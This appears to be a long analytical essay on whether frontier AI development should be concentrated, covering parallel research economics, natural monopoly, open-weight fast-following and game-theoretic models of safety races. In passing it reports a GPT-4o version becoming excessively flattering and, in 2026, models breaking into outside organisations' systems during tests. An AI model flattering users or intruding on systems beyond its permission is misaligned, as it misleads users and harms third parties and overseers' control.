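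Parallel attempts can even save money. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a RAND Corporation study of how the US Air Force ran its research, recommended them when the technical advance is large, the best approach is uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Nelson gave the example of a new fighter aircraft in a 1961 article, which Scherer describes. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Testing then shows whether the design is good, which has a 40% chance, or poor. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes 20 months, while finishing a poor one costs $100 million and takes 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes and finishes a good one if there is one.

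| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three are best. Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the option to build prototypes one after another and stop at the first good design. Building up to three this way would cost $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but take 65.7 months.

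In AI, this reasoning supports running many small experiments in parallel, since each costs little compared with the final run. It gives less support to several full-size runs, because most of the money is spent before anyone can compare the results. Scherer adds that parallel projects become more attractive if teams can learn from each other while they work. Teams in one organisation can do this easily, but rivals that keep their methods secret cannot.

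Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that rival firms tend to choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two firms share a reward equally if both succeed, and one of them could switch to a less common method with the same chance of success. The switch would make it more likely that exactly one firm succeeds, and less likely that both succeed or both fail. Society would gain, but half of the gain would go to the other firm, which would share the reward less often. If the less common method costs more, the firm considering it may therefore decide not to switch, even when switching would be worthwhile for society.

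Crowding also appears in later models. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms that choose between a traditional and an innovative method. With patent protection, the firms duplicate too much work on the innovative method unless they are equally good at using it. *On the Direction of Innovation* attributes crowding to firms that enter a popular line of research without considering how their entry harms the firms already there. A popular line may consist of small improvements that are easy to find.

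### Back-ups and the Manhattan Project

A back-up training run can be worth its cost even if nobody uses the resulting model. Suppose a run costs $500 million and has a 10% chance of producing a model too poor to use. A second, independent run would cut the chance of having no usable model from 10% to 1%. It would be worth paying for if that outcome would cost more than about $5.6 billion ($500 million divided by 0.09). Separate developers provide this back-up without planning to. When Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly outperform its competitors, customers could buy other companies' models.

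A single project would have to pay for such back-ups deliberately, as the Manhattan Project did. It needed uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and nobody knew which way of producing the material would work. According to Scherer, American officials initially supported five approaches, each of which they expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. They took four into production.

The leaders of the American atomic bomb project changed their minds several times between 1940 and 1943 about which approaches were most promising. In December 1941 they favoured gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge as ways to enrich uranium. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, later helped produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The centrifuge proved too difficult at the time, and they cancelled its production plant in November 1942. If they had chosen only the centrifuge in 1941, they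 would have lost about a year. The project also developed two bomb designs, one using uranium and the other plutonium, and the United States used both in the war.

Private companies do the same on a smaller scale. In 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon, and chose five for further experiments.

In Scherer's calculations, the best number of parallel attempts rises with the value and difficulty of success. Both were extreme for the atomic bomb, and a single AI project under less pressure might fund fewer alternatives. Scherer also notes that an organisation running several projects may favour the same broad approach in all of them, which makes the additional attempts less valuable.

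## Will the market shrink to one or two developers on its own?

The market is unlikely to shrink to one or two developers in the next few years, although it may support only a handful at the frontier. Rising training costs favour fewer firms, but competitors have so far matched each leading model within months. That could change if the owners of chips deny rivals access to them, or if AI systems speed up their own development so much that a small lead grows.

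### The cost test

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q, which two firms could divide into Q₁ and Q₂. The market is a natural monopoly if, however they divide it:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Markets usually shrink to one or two companies when starting production is expensive and each extra unit is cheap. Suppose a developer pays $6 billion to train a model and then $1 to answer each batch of requests. One developer could answer 10 billion batches for $16 billion. Two developers with half the market each would pay $11 billion each, or $22 billion in total, because each would have to train its own model.

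If customers see no difference between the two models, each developer will undercut the other until the price is close to $1. Neither then recovers its $6 billion, so one of them eventually leaves and the other can raise its price.

High fixed costs do not always shrink a market to one or two firms. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a law review essay by Goldstein and Salib (2026), gives the example of a factory that makes ping-pong balls. If one factory can supply the whole world, a second is a waste. But if the first is at full capacity, a new firm may be able to build the second as cheaply as the existing firm could. Airlines and power plants looked like natural monopolies and turned out not to be.

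Duplicate training also matters less in a bigger market. With 100 billion batches, one developer would pay $106 billion and two would pay $112 billion between them. The market is still a natural monopoly by the cost test, but the second training run adds less than 6% to the total, which customers might pay for a choice of models.

### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra point out that spending on compute for frontier models had grown about threefold a year. If revenue grows more slowly, it can support fewer and fewer developers. A model is also useful for many purposes, so a company that has paid to train one for writing software can adapt it to health advice fairly cheaply. Newcomers have trouble hiring, because researchers prefer to work where there are already plenty of chips and strong colleagues.

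Data may give established developers another advantage. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) describe a feedback loop in which the most popular product collects the most information from its users, improves the fastest and so attracts more users. They expect only one or a few underlying models to survive for many kinds of use. Newcomers also find it harder to collect text from the internet than the first developers did. In one survey that Korinek and Vipra cite, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software.

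Korinek and Vipra are less worried about the feedback loop. They note that user data is not the main source of improvement, and that one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins, unlike a member of a social network. They think habit matters more, because it makes users slow to switch.

They also warn that a crowded market can still shrink to a few firms. Many online platforms of the early 2000s competed fiercely at a loss for years, until only one or a few remained. Investors covered the losses because they hoped to own the survivor.

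### The case for fast-following

Goldstein and Salib reply that a competitor does not need to match the leader immediately. It can fast-follow, which means reaching the leader's earlier level of capability some months later at much lower cost. They expect fast-following to continue indefinitely, for two reasons. First, they cite an Epoch AI estimate that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. Second, under the scaling laws, a developer that spends much less than the leader gets a model that is only slightly worse.

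Over short periods, falling costs help followers less than one might expect. If costs halve every eight months, waiting six months saves about 40%, and it takes two years to save seven-eighths. Diminishing returns to compute help followers more. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with corrected constants, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute has about 28% more reducible loss, which many customers might accept at a lower price. Followers also save money through imitation and distillation.

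Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024. V3 outperformed GPT-4, though its final training run cost just over $5 million and GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The $5 million figure leaves out the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now repeat V3's final run for about $5 million.

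A later comparison is more striking because the models are only months apart. A May 2026 table from Epoch AI lists estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

| Model | Release | Score | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
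| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score within six months of GPT-5's release, using about an eleventh of the compute. It scored slightly above Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI marks the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, and the margins of error on all three scores overlap, but the difference in compute is too large for modest errors to explain.

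Goldstein and Salib argue that reinforcement learning has made the feedback loop from users much less important, because it depends mainly on well-built virtual environments in which models practise hard tasks. Too much training on users' preferences can even do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data might matter again if models have to learn jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. Even if it doesn't, someone has to pay engineers to build the environments, and this additional fixed cost is also a reason to expect fewer firms.

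### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models are the best test of fast-following, because anyone with enough chips can run them in competition with the leader. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag by finding when a closed model, whose weights are secret, first reached the same score. Epoch AI originally estimated an average lag of three months and updated this to four in May 2026.

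Gaps in particular skills may be larger than overall scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags in cyber capabilities and on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The most recent overall figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), who used an index designed for comparisons over time.

| What the test covers | Open-weight models | Lag | Source |
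|---|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | Best on the test | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall capability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 93 days | Raschka |
| Overall capability, 3 December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon) | 177 days | Raschka |

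Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, but a lag is smallest on release day and grows until the next release. Developers can also tune models to well-known tests, and Raschka notes that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

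A business often only needs a model that is good enough. The research firm RedMonk treats the closed models of November 2025 as a possible threshold for "good enough", and thinks open-weight models reached it between April and July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of its analysis. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) agree in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the latest open-weight models can do much of the programming work behind Anthropic's growth, though they thought nobody had used DeepSeek-R1, an earlier open-weight model, for valuable work.

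On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. This shows that some customers switch readily. However, OpenRouter's figures don't cover the whole market, because many businesses buy directly from developers. Anthropic's revenue still grew rapidly over the same period.

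Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could soon widen to nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning steps that followers would like to copy. Nine months is a projection, and no test has yet found an overall lag that long. But if it is right, fast-following depends on access to chips and to the leading models' answers, not only on the scaling laws that Goldstein and Salib expect to sustain it.

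### Turnover, entry and prices

A market that was already tipping towards one firm would probably have a stable leader. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the top score on its index passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google again in February 2026 and back to OpenAI in March. Some of these leads were far smaller than the margin of error, so the two companies were probably roughly level.

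By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's index. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that on another index, the model led only at its most expensive setting and otherwise tied with the best competing models. In OpenAI's own charts, which the company chose for an announcement, its new models usually reached a given score at a much lower price.

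Newcomers with enough money have also been able to reach the frontier. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models ranked above the original GPT-4 by users' votes. Elon Musk's xAI was among the top three within 17 months of its founding. Amazon joined the stronger open-weight developers when it released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026.

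Other companies gave up their independence. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for these deals. Since then, xAI has become part of SpaceX. Small independent developers seem to be the ones at risk, while those with a rich owner or backer can keep going.

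Prices have fallen quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text with its GPT-4 models by 92% in less than 20 months, while the models became faster and better. Goldstein and Salib compare OpenAI's o3, which cost $10 per million input tokens, with the more capable GPT-5, which cost $1.25 in August 2025. This drop took less than four months, based on Epoch AI's April release date for o3, though Goldstein and Salib put it at about eight.

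These comparisons understate how much the price of a fixed level of capability fell, because the later model was better each time. They may overstate how much the cost of finishing a task fell, because newer models often generate more text before they answer. Competition from developers that trail the leaders also pushes prices down. Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and scores about the same on a widely used index, according to @IT.

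Low prices are good evidence that developers are competing now, but weak evidence that competition will last. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. In the two-developer example, prices also barely cover running costs just before one developer leaves the market.

Followers have the same problem. RedMonk points out that most companies behind open-weight models pay for them with income from another business, such as Nvidia's chips or Alibaba's cloud services. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have no such business, though the Chinese state supports them. Some developers are also becoming less open. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed after years of publishing Llama's weights, and Moonshot AI attached stricter licence terms to Kimi K3.

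### How many developers can revenue support?

Forethought's simple rule is that two projects can survive if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, because each can pay for its own training with half of the revenue. By the same reasoning, n equal projects can survive if revenue is more than n times the cost. A single project might still be cheaper for society, but the market would not necessarily produce one. Antitrust law would also make it harder for the remaining projects to merge.

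The rule should count only the revenue left after the cost of running the models, and it should allow for competition, which may reduce the total. If a second developer's arrival halved this remaining revenue, each developer would get a quarter of the original amount, so the original amount would have to be four times the training cost.

The answer also depends heavily on which costs count as training. For 2025, Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI's revenue at more than $13 billion and the cost of serving its users at perhaps $5 billion, which leaves $8 billion. They compare this with a training run of about $1 billion, so OpenAI's customers alone could have paid for eight such runs. But OpenAI was also projected to spend about $9 billion that year on all its research and development computing. Its customers could not have covered that for even one developer like OpenAI, and investors had to make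 up the difference. A follower that can skip many of the experiments would spend somewhere between $1 billion and $9 billion.

Korinek and Vipra left open whether costs or revenue would grow faster. In 2026, revenue has at least kept up with costs. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters, while its spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI's revenue rose about 1.75-fold over the same six months, or roughly threefold a year, which matches the planned growth in its computing budget. If this continues, the market should be able to support more than one developer, though this is only two quarters of growth.

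Goldstein and Salib add that some market power may be useful. They draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that firms innovate most when competition forces them to improve their products but still lets them profit from the improvements. A developer with a few months' lead can charge more until others catch up, and use the profit to pay for its next model. Goldstein and Salib suggest that today's concentration might therefore be close to ideal. This is a plausible conjecture, but they do not measure how long a lead would have to last to pay for a frontier model.

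### Chips and cloud services

Goldstein and Salib chose to analyse only the market for models, not the more concentrated markets for chips and cloud services. According to Narechania and Sitaraman, Nvidia had 80 to 95% of the market for the graphics processors used in AI, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the smallest chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. Customers rarely switch between them, and some have said they would not do so even for a 20% discount.

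Vertical integration means one company operates at several of these stages. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and builds them into its own products. Such a company could charge competing developers more for computing power, serve its own model first when chips are scarce, or bundle its model with office software that customers already use. Open weights would not prevent these practices, because whoever downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Korinek and Vipra point out that vertical integration can also lower prices, because customers no longer pay a separate profit margin at each stage.

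Goldstein and Salib acknowledge leaving this out, and argue that the effects are hard to predict. Google's move into chips, for example, gave Nvidia a competitor. They also accept that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture much of the profit from AI even if the market for models stays competitive.

So far, developers have not needed to own chips to succeed. Anthropic has overtaken Google and SpaceXAI on Raschka's index even though it rents chips from both. Its suppliers evidently prefer collecting rent to shutting out a competitor. Chinese developers' difficulties show how much harm a supplier could do by withholding chips, although a government, not a commercial rival, cut off their access.

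Narechania and Sitaraman want rules before any such abuse occurs. Among other measures, they propose requiring cloud companies to serve all developers on equal terms, or separating the cloud business from model development. Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now. They particularly oppose licensing one developer as a regulated utility, because that would end the variety of research attempts.

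### Could a small lead grow?

Fast-following works only if the leader does not pull away. Recursive self-improvement, where AI systems speed up the development of their successors, could widen the lead. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, in which the developer with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one, which speeds up the one after that. They expect the leader to move further ahead as long as progress does not become harder too quickly.

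A developer's lead can grow in capability even if it stays the same in months. Suppose a follower always matches the leader's model three months later. If the amount of research their models can do doubles every year, the leader's model can do 19% more than the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's model can do eight times as much. Customers might then have little use for the follower's model, and the leader could use its advantage to obtain more chips or better methods, which would lengthen the three-month lag.

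The available evidence does not show any one developer pulling steadily ahead. Developers were already using AI for much of their programming in 2024, when Google reported that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. Yet open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the leading models, and the top position has continued to pass between developers. Faster programming also speeds up only part of research. If half of a project's time goes on writing code and half on waiting for experiments, making the coding ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster. A shortage of chips for experiments would therefore limit how much AI could speed up its own development.

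Some signs point the other way. Between Epoch AI's two estimates, the average gap between open-weight and closed models grew from 7 to 8 points on its index, and from three months to four. This change is small and could be due to chance. More importantly, public tests cannot detect a lead that a developer keeps to itself. A company whose best model was speeding up its research might not release it, and the developers behind it could not then learn from the model's answers.

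Forethought takes this risk seriously but thinks governments could limit it. They could oversee how the leader trains and uses its models, or require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. They could also make it sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, so a model with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is roughly ten months behind. Open-weight models are closer to the frontier than that, so the rule would change little today, but it would stop a leader from getting much further ahead.

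## Would fewer developers race less?

Fewer developers would probably race less, but two can still race hard. Most of the benefit comes from removing the last rival, or from a rule that binds every developer. Merging Western developers would leave China as a competitor and might prompt it to speed up.

Race dynamics are the pressure on a developer to cut safety work because a rival may release its model first. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour takes staff, chips and time that could go into the next model. If one developer spends three extra months on tests and its rival does not, the rival may win the customers. Each might prefer to wait, but only if the other waits too.

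### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a competition between n teams to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

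A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. When the other important number, µ, is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all choose the same level of safety. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more likely to fail, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

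s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Adding teams raises the risk because each team wins less often and so has less to lose from carelessness, while the gain from skimping on safety stays the same.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the case where µ is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
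|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this case, more teams, more enmity and knowledge of the teams' capabilities all raise the risk. A team that knows it is weak takes larger risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. But a leader that sees it is far ahead can be careful, so at the lower level of enmity, full information is safer than private information.

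More teams can also make the race safer. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These percentages depend entirely on the values of µ and e, which nobody can measure for real developers. The model also assumes a single prize and a single decision about safety, whereas real developers release systems repeatedly and can react to each other.

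### Later models of the race

Luck plays no part in the scoring of Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it to a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the chance that state 1 wins is:

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by 0.5 has a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then improves a state's odds of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that states run less risk when they can see each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except in very decisive races.

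By this reasoning, today's commercial race should be less dangerous than a race for permanent dominance, because competitors have so far matched each leading model within months. Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead more decisive, and then even two developers would have a strong reason to cut corners.

Economists disagree about whether the number of rivals matters beyond two. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) modelled developers that choose how tightly to restrict their products. The least restricted product sets the risk for everyone. One developer is safest and two are worst. Further rivals make developers less reckless because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many contenders. With N equal developers, the benefit of loosening restrictions is roughly proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers,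 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. However, in Polborn's formula two developers are worse than three only if the prize is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe.

A later paper that Polborn also co-wrote, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), reaches a different result. It models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Firms may even race when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. According to an article by the economists' school, UChicago Harris (2026), they do so because a catastrophe would hit each firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

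Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how much the number of developers might matter. Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but delays profits and may let a rival win the market. A developer accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative danger by at least:

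Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much value profits lose when they arrive a month later. κ measures how much finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Under a common rule, all developers slow down together and their odds don't change, so the threshold is only r.

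| Developers | Threshold for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would race at the scenario's speed. The results therefore show how the danger might change with the number of developers, but they don't measure how large it is.

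Going from four developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, while a common rule for all four lowers it by 75 points. Setting N to 1 in the formula leaves only r, so a single developer would choose the same pace that a common rule would set. On these numbers, a partial merger achieves a little over a third of the reduction that a full merger or a common rule would.

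The calculation assumes that adding a developer does not raise the total danger at a given pace. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount, developers may each slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five developers.

In Gan's model, the race would also end if every developer published all its findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. All would slow to the pace of the common rule. But in practice, developers publish late and leave much out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

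### Can rivals slow down without merging?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled when two competing firms would choose to stop advancing their technology. The firms' profits grow with their technology, but each advance by the leader raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, but never earlier than a monopolist would, and a monopolist also accepts some risk for profit. If firms learn of a rival's stop only after a long delay, or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both may continue until disaster strikes.

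In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that research. The firms race when risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

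A simple case of Fudenberg and Koh's later model shows how much risk profit-seeking firms might accept. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, that safety research advances half as fast as the firms can, and that the yearly chance of disaster is constant once technology gets ahead of safety. Pacing is then more profitable for both only if that chance exceeds 10% a year. The firms count only their own lost profits, so the public would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

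Pacing is also harder if firms can hide their best models for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Merging the firms would solve this, but outside inspection of unreleased models might too.

If one developer slows down, others might too. UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a developer credibly promises to go slower, its competitors also slow down. In Gan's model, the response depends on the number of rivals. When N developers are nearly level, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as the other value each has at stake. That multiple is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four. So developers would be more likely to follow each other's restraint if there were fewer of them, although Gan finds that one developer slowing down achieves much less than a common rule.

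### Rules and competition on safety

Forethought points out that teams within a single project might still race each other. They could, for example, compete for chips or credit and play down a fault that would delay their work. But one manager could order all the teams to stop, whereas ordering separate companies to stop would require legal authority.

Forethought also considers it fairly feasible for governments to regulate the harmful effects of racing among Western companies, but the effect of such rules depends on what they limit. If every developer in Gan's model had to raise its safety share of compute from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe with three developers would fall from 75% to 54%. The developers would respond by spending 75% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%, which would undo some of the benefit. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super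 Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties.

Developers can also cooperate voluntarily. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests joint tests, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety work, and agreements to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Fear of antitrust law may deter developers from cooperating, even where the law would allow it.

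Competition may improve safety. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's products and to publish safety research to look responsible. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which Felstead cites as an example of cooperation. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its mistakes.

Commercial competition is likely to do more to fix faults that customers notice, such as poor reliability, than to reduce catastrophic risk. A business will pay more for a model that does not delete its files by mistake. It has less reason to pay to prevent a catastrophe that would affect everyone, whichever model they had bought.

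The developers most tempted to cut corners on safety may be those that are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could gain speed by making unsafe choices. Players who were behind tended to make unsafe choices more often, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. If companies behave the same way, absorbing the lagging ones would reduce racing more than merging the leaders. But a game with volunteers is weak evidence about companies, because employees, customers and regulators can all object to a company's choices.

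### The United States and China

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A merger of Western developers could end the race between the companies without ending the one between the superpowers.

Having fewer developers might nevertheless make a slowdown easier. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China's pace did not change, American developers could stop for up to seven months before losing the lead. Merging four equal developers might add five months of overall progress, which would extend the lead to 12 months. The merged developer could use the extra time for safety work just before its models became dangerous.

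China has several developers near the frontier, so it could respond by merging them, which might bring a similar gain. If China also gained five months, the American lead would return to seven months, but both countries would reach dangerous capabilities five months earlier. That would leave less time for safety research, without a larger American lead to make up for it.

Forethought expects a Western merger to make China speed up and try harder to steal model weights. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. If the United States had merged its developers to beat China, its leaders would find it politically harder to stop development when necessary, even with a long lead.

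The US government already treats AI as a race. Its 2025 action plan is titled *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 President Trump played down calls for a slowdown, according to an NPR report cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The same paper notes that some people treat even misalignment, the danger that AI will pursue goals its developers did not intend, as a reason to race.

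*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers an explanation for this. A catastrophe would hurt both countries whichever of them caused it, so neither can escape the danger by holding back. Coming second hurts only the loser, so each country gives more weight to losing than to the danger they share. The argument depends on the winner taking everything. If the country in second place could catch up a few months later, as Chinese developers have done so far, it would lose less by waiting.

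In models of international races, a larger gap between countries is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a country uses a new technology before learning how to make it safe. If hostility is moderate, or the country that is behind is not very capable, that country holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model in which a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A Western merger could increase both the gap and the hostility, which would make the net effect on risk unclear.

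The leader might instead share other technical discoveries with the country behind if that country gives up the dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) considered such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*. It needs no outside enforcer as long as both sides do better by keeping it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

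### What developers did in 2026

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

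The next month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is the clearest sign that competition weakened a commitment to safety, because the new condition refers directly to rivals.

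Both leading companies nevertheless paused some of their work that summer, after their models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

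These pauses show that a company with close rivals can stop some of its training for a few weeks, but not that rivals can agree to slow down. Each company was dealing with faults in its own systems and may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits or new laws. The pauses covered only some kinds of training, and by December both companies had newer models on sale.

In September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower gains in capability so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

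The statements suggest that several leading developers would accept a common limit, as most of the race models predict. However, it is easy to voice support, and none of these statements committed a company to a slower pace. A company may also have commercial reasons to favour a rule that binds its rivals.

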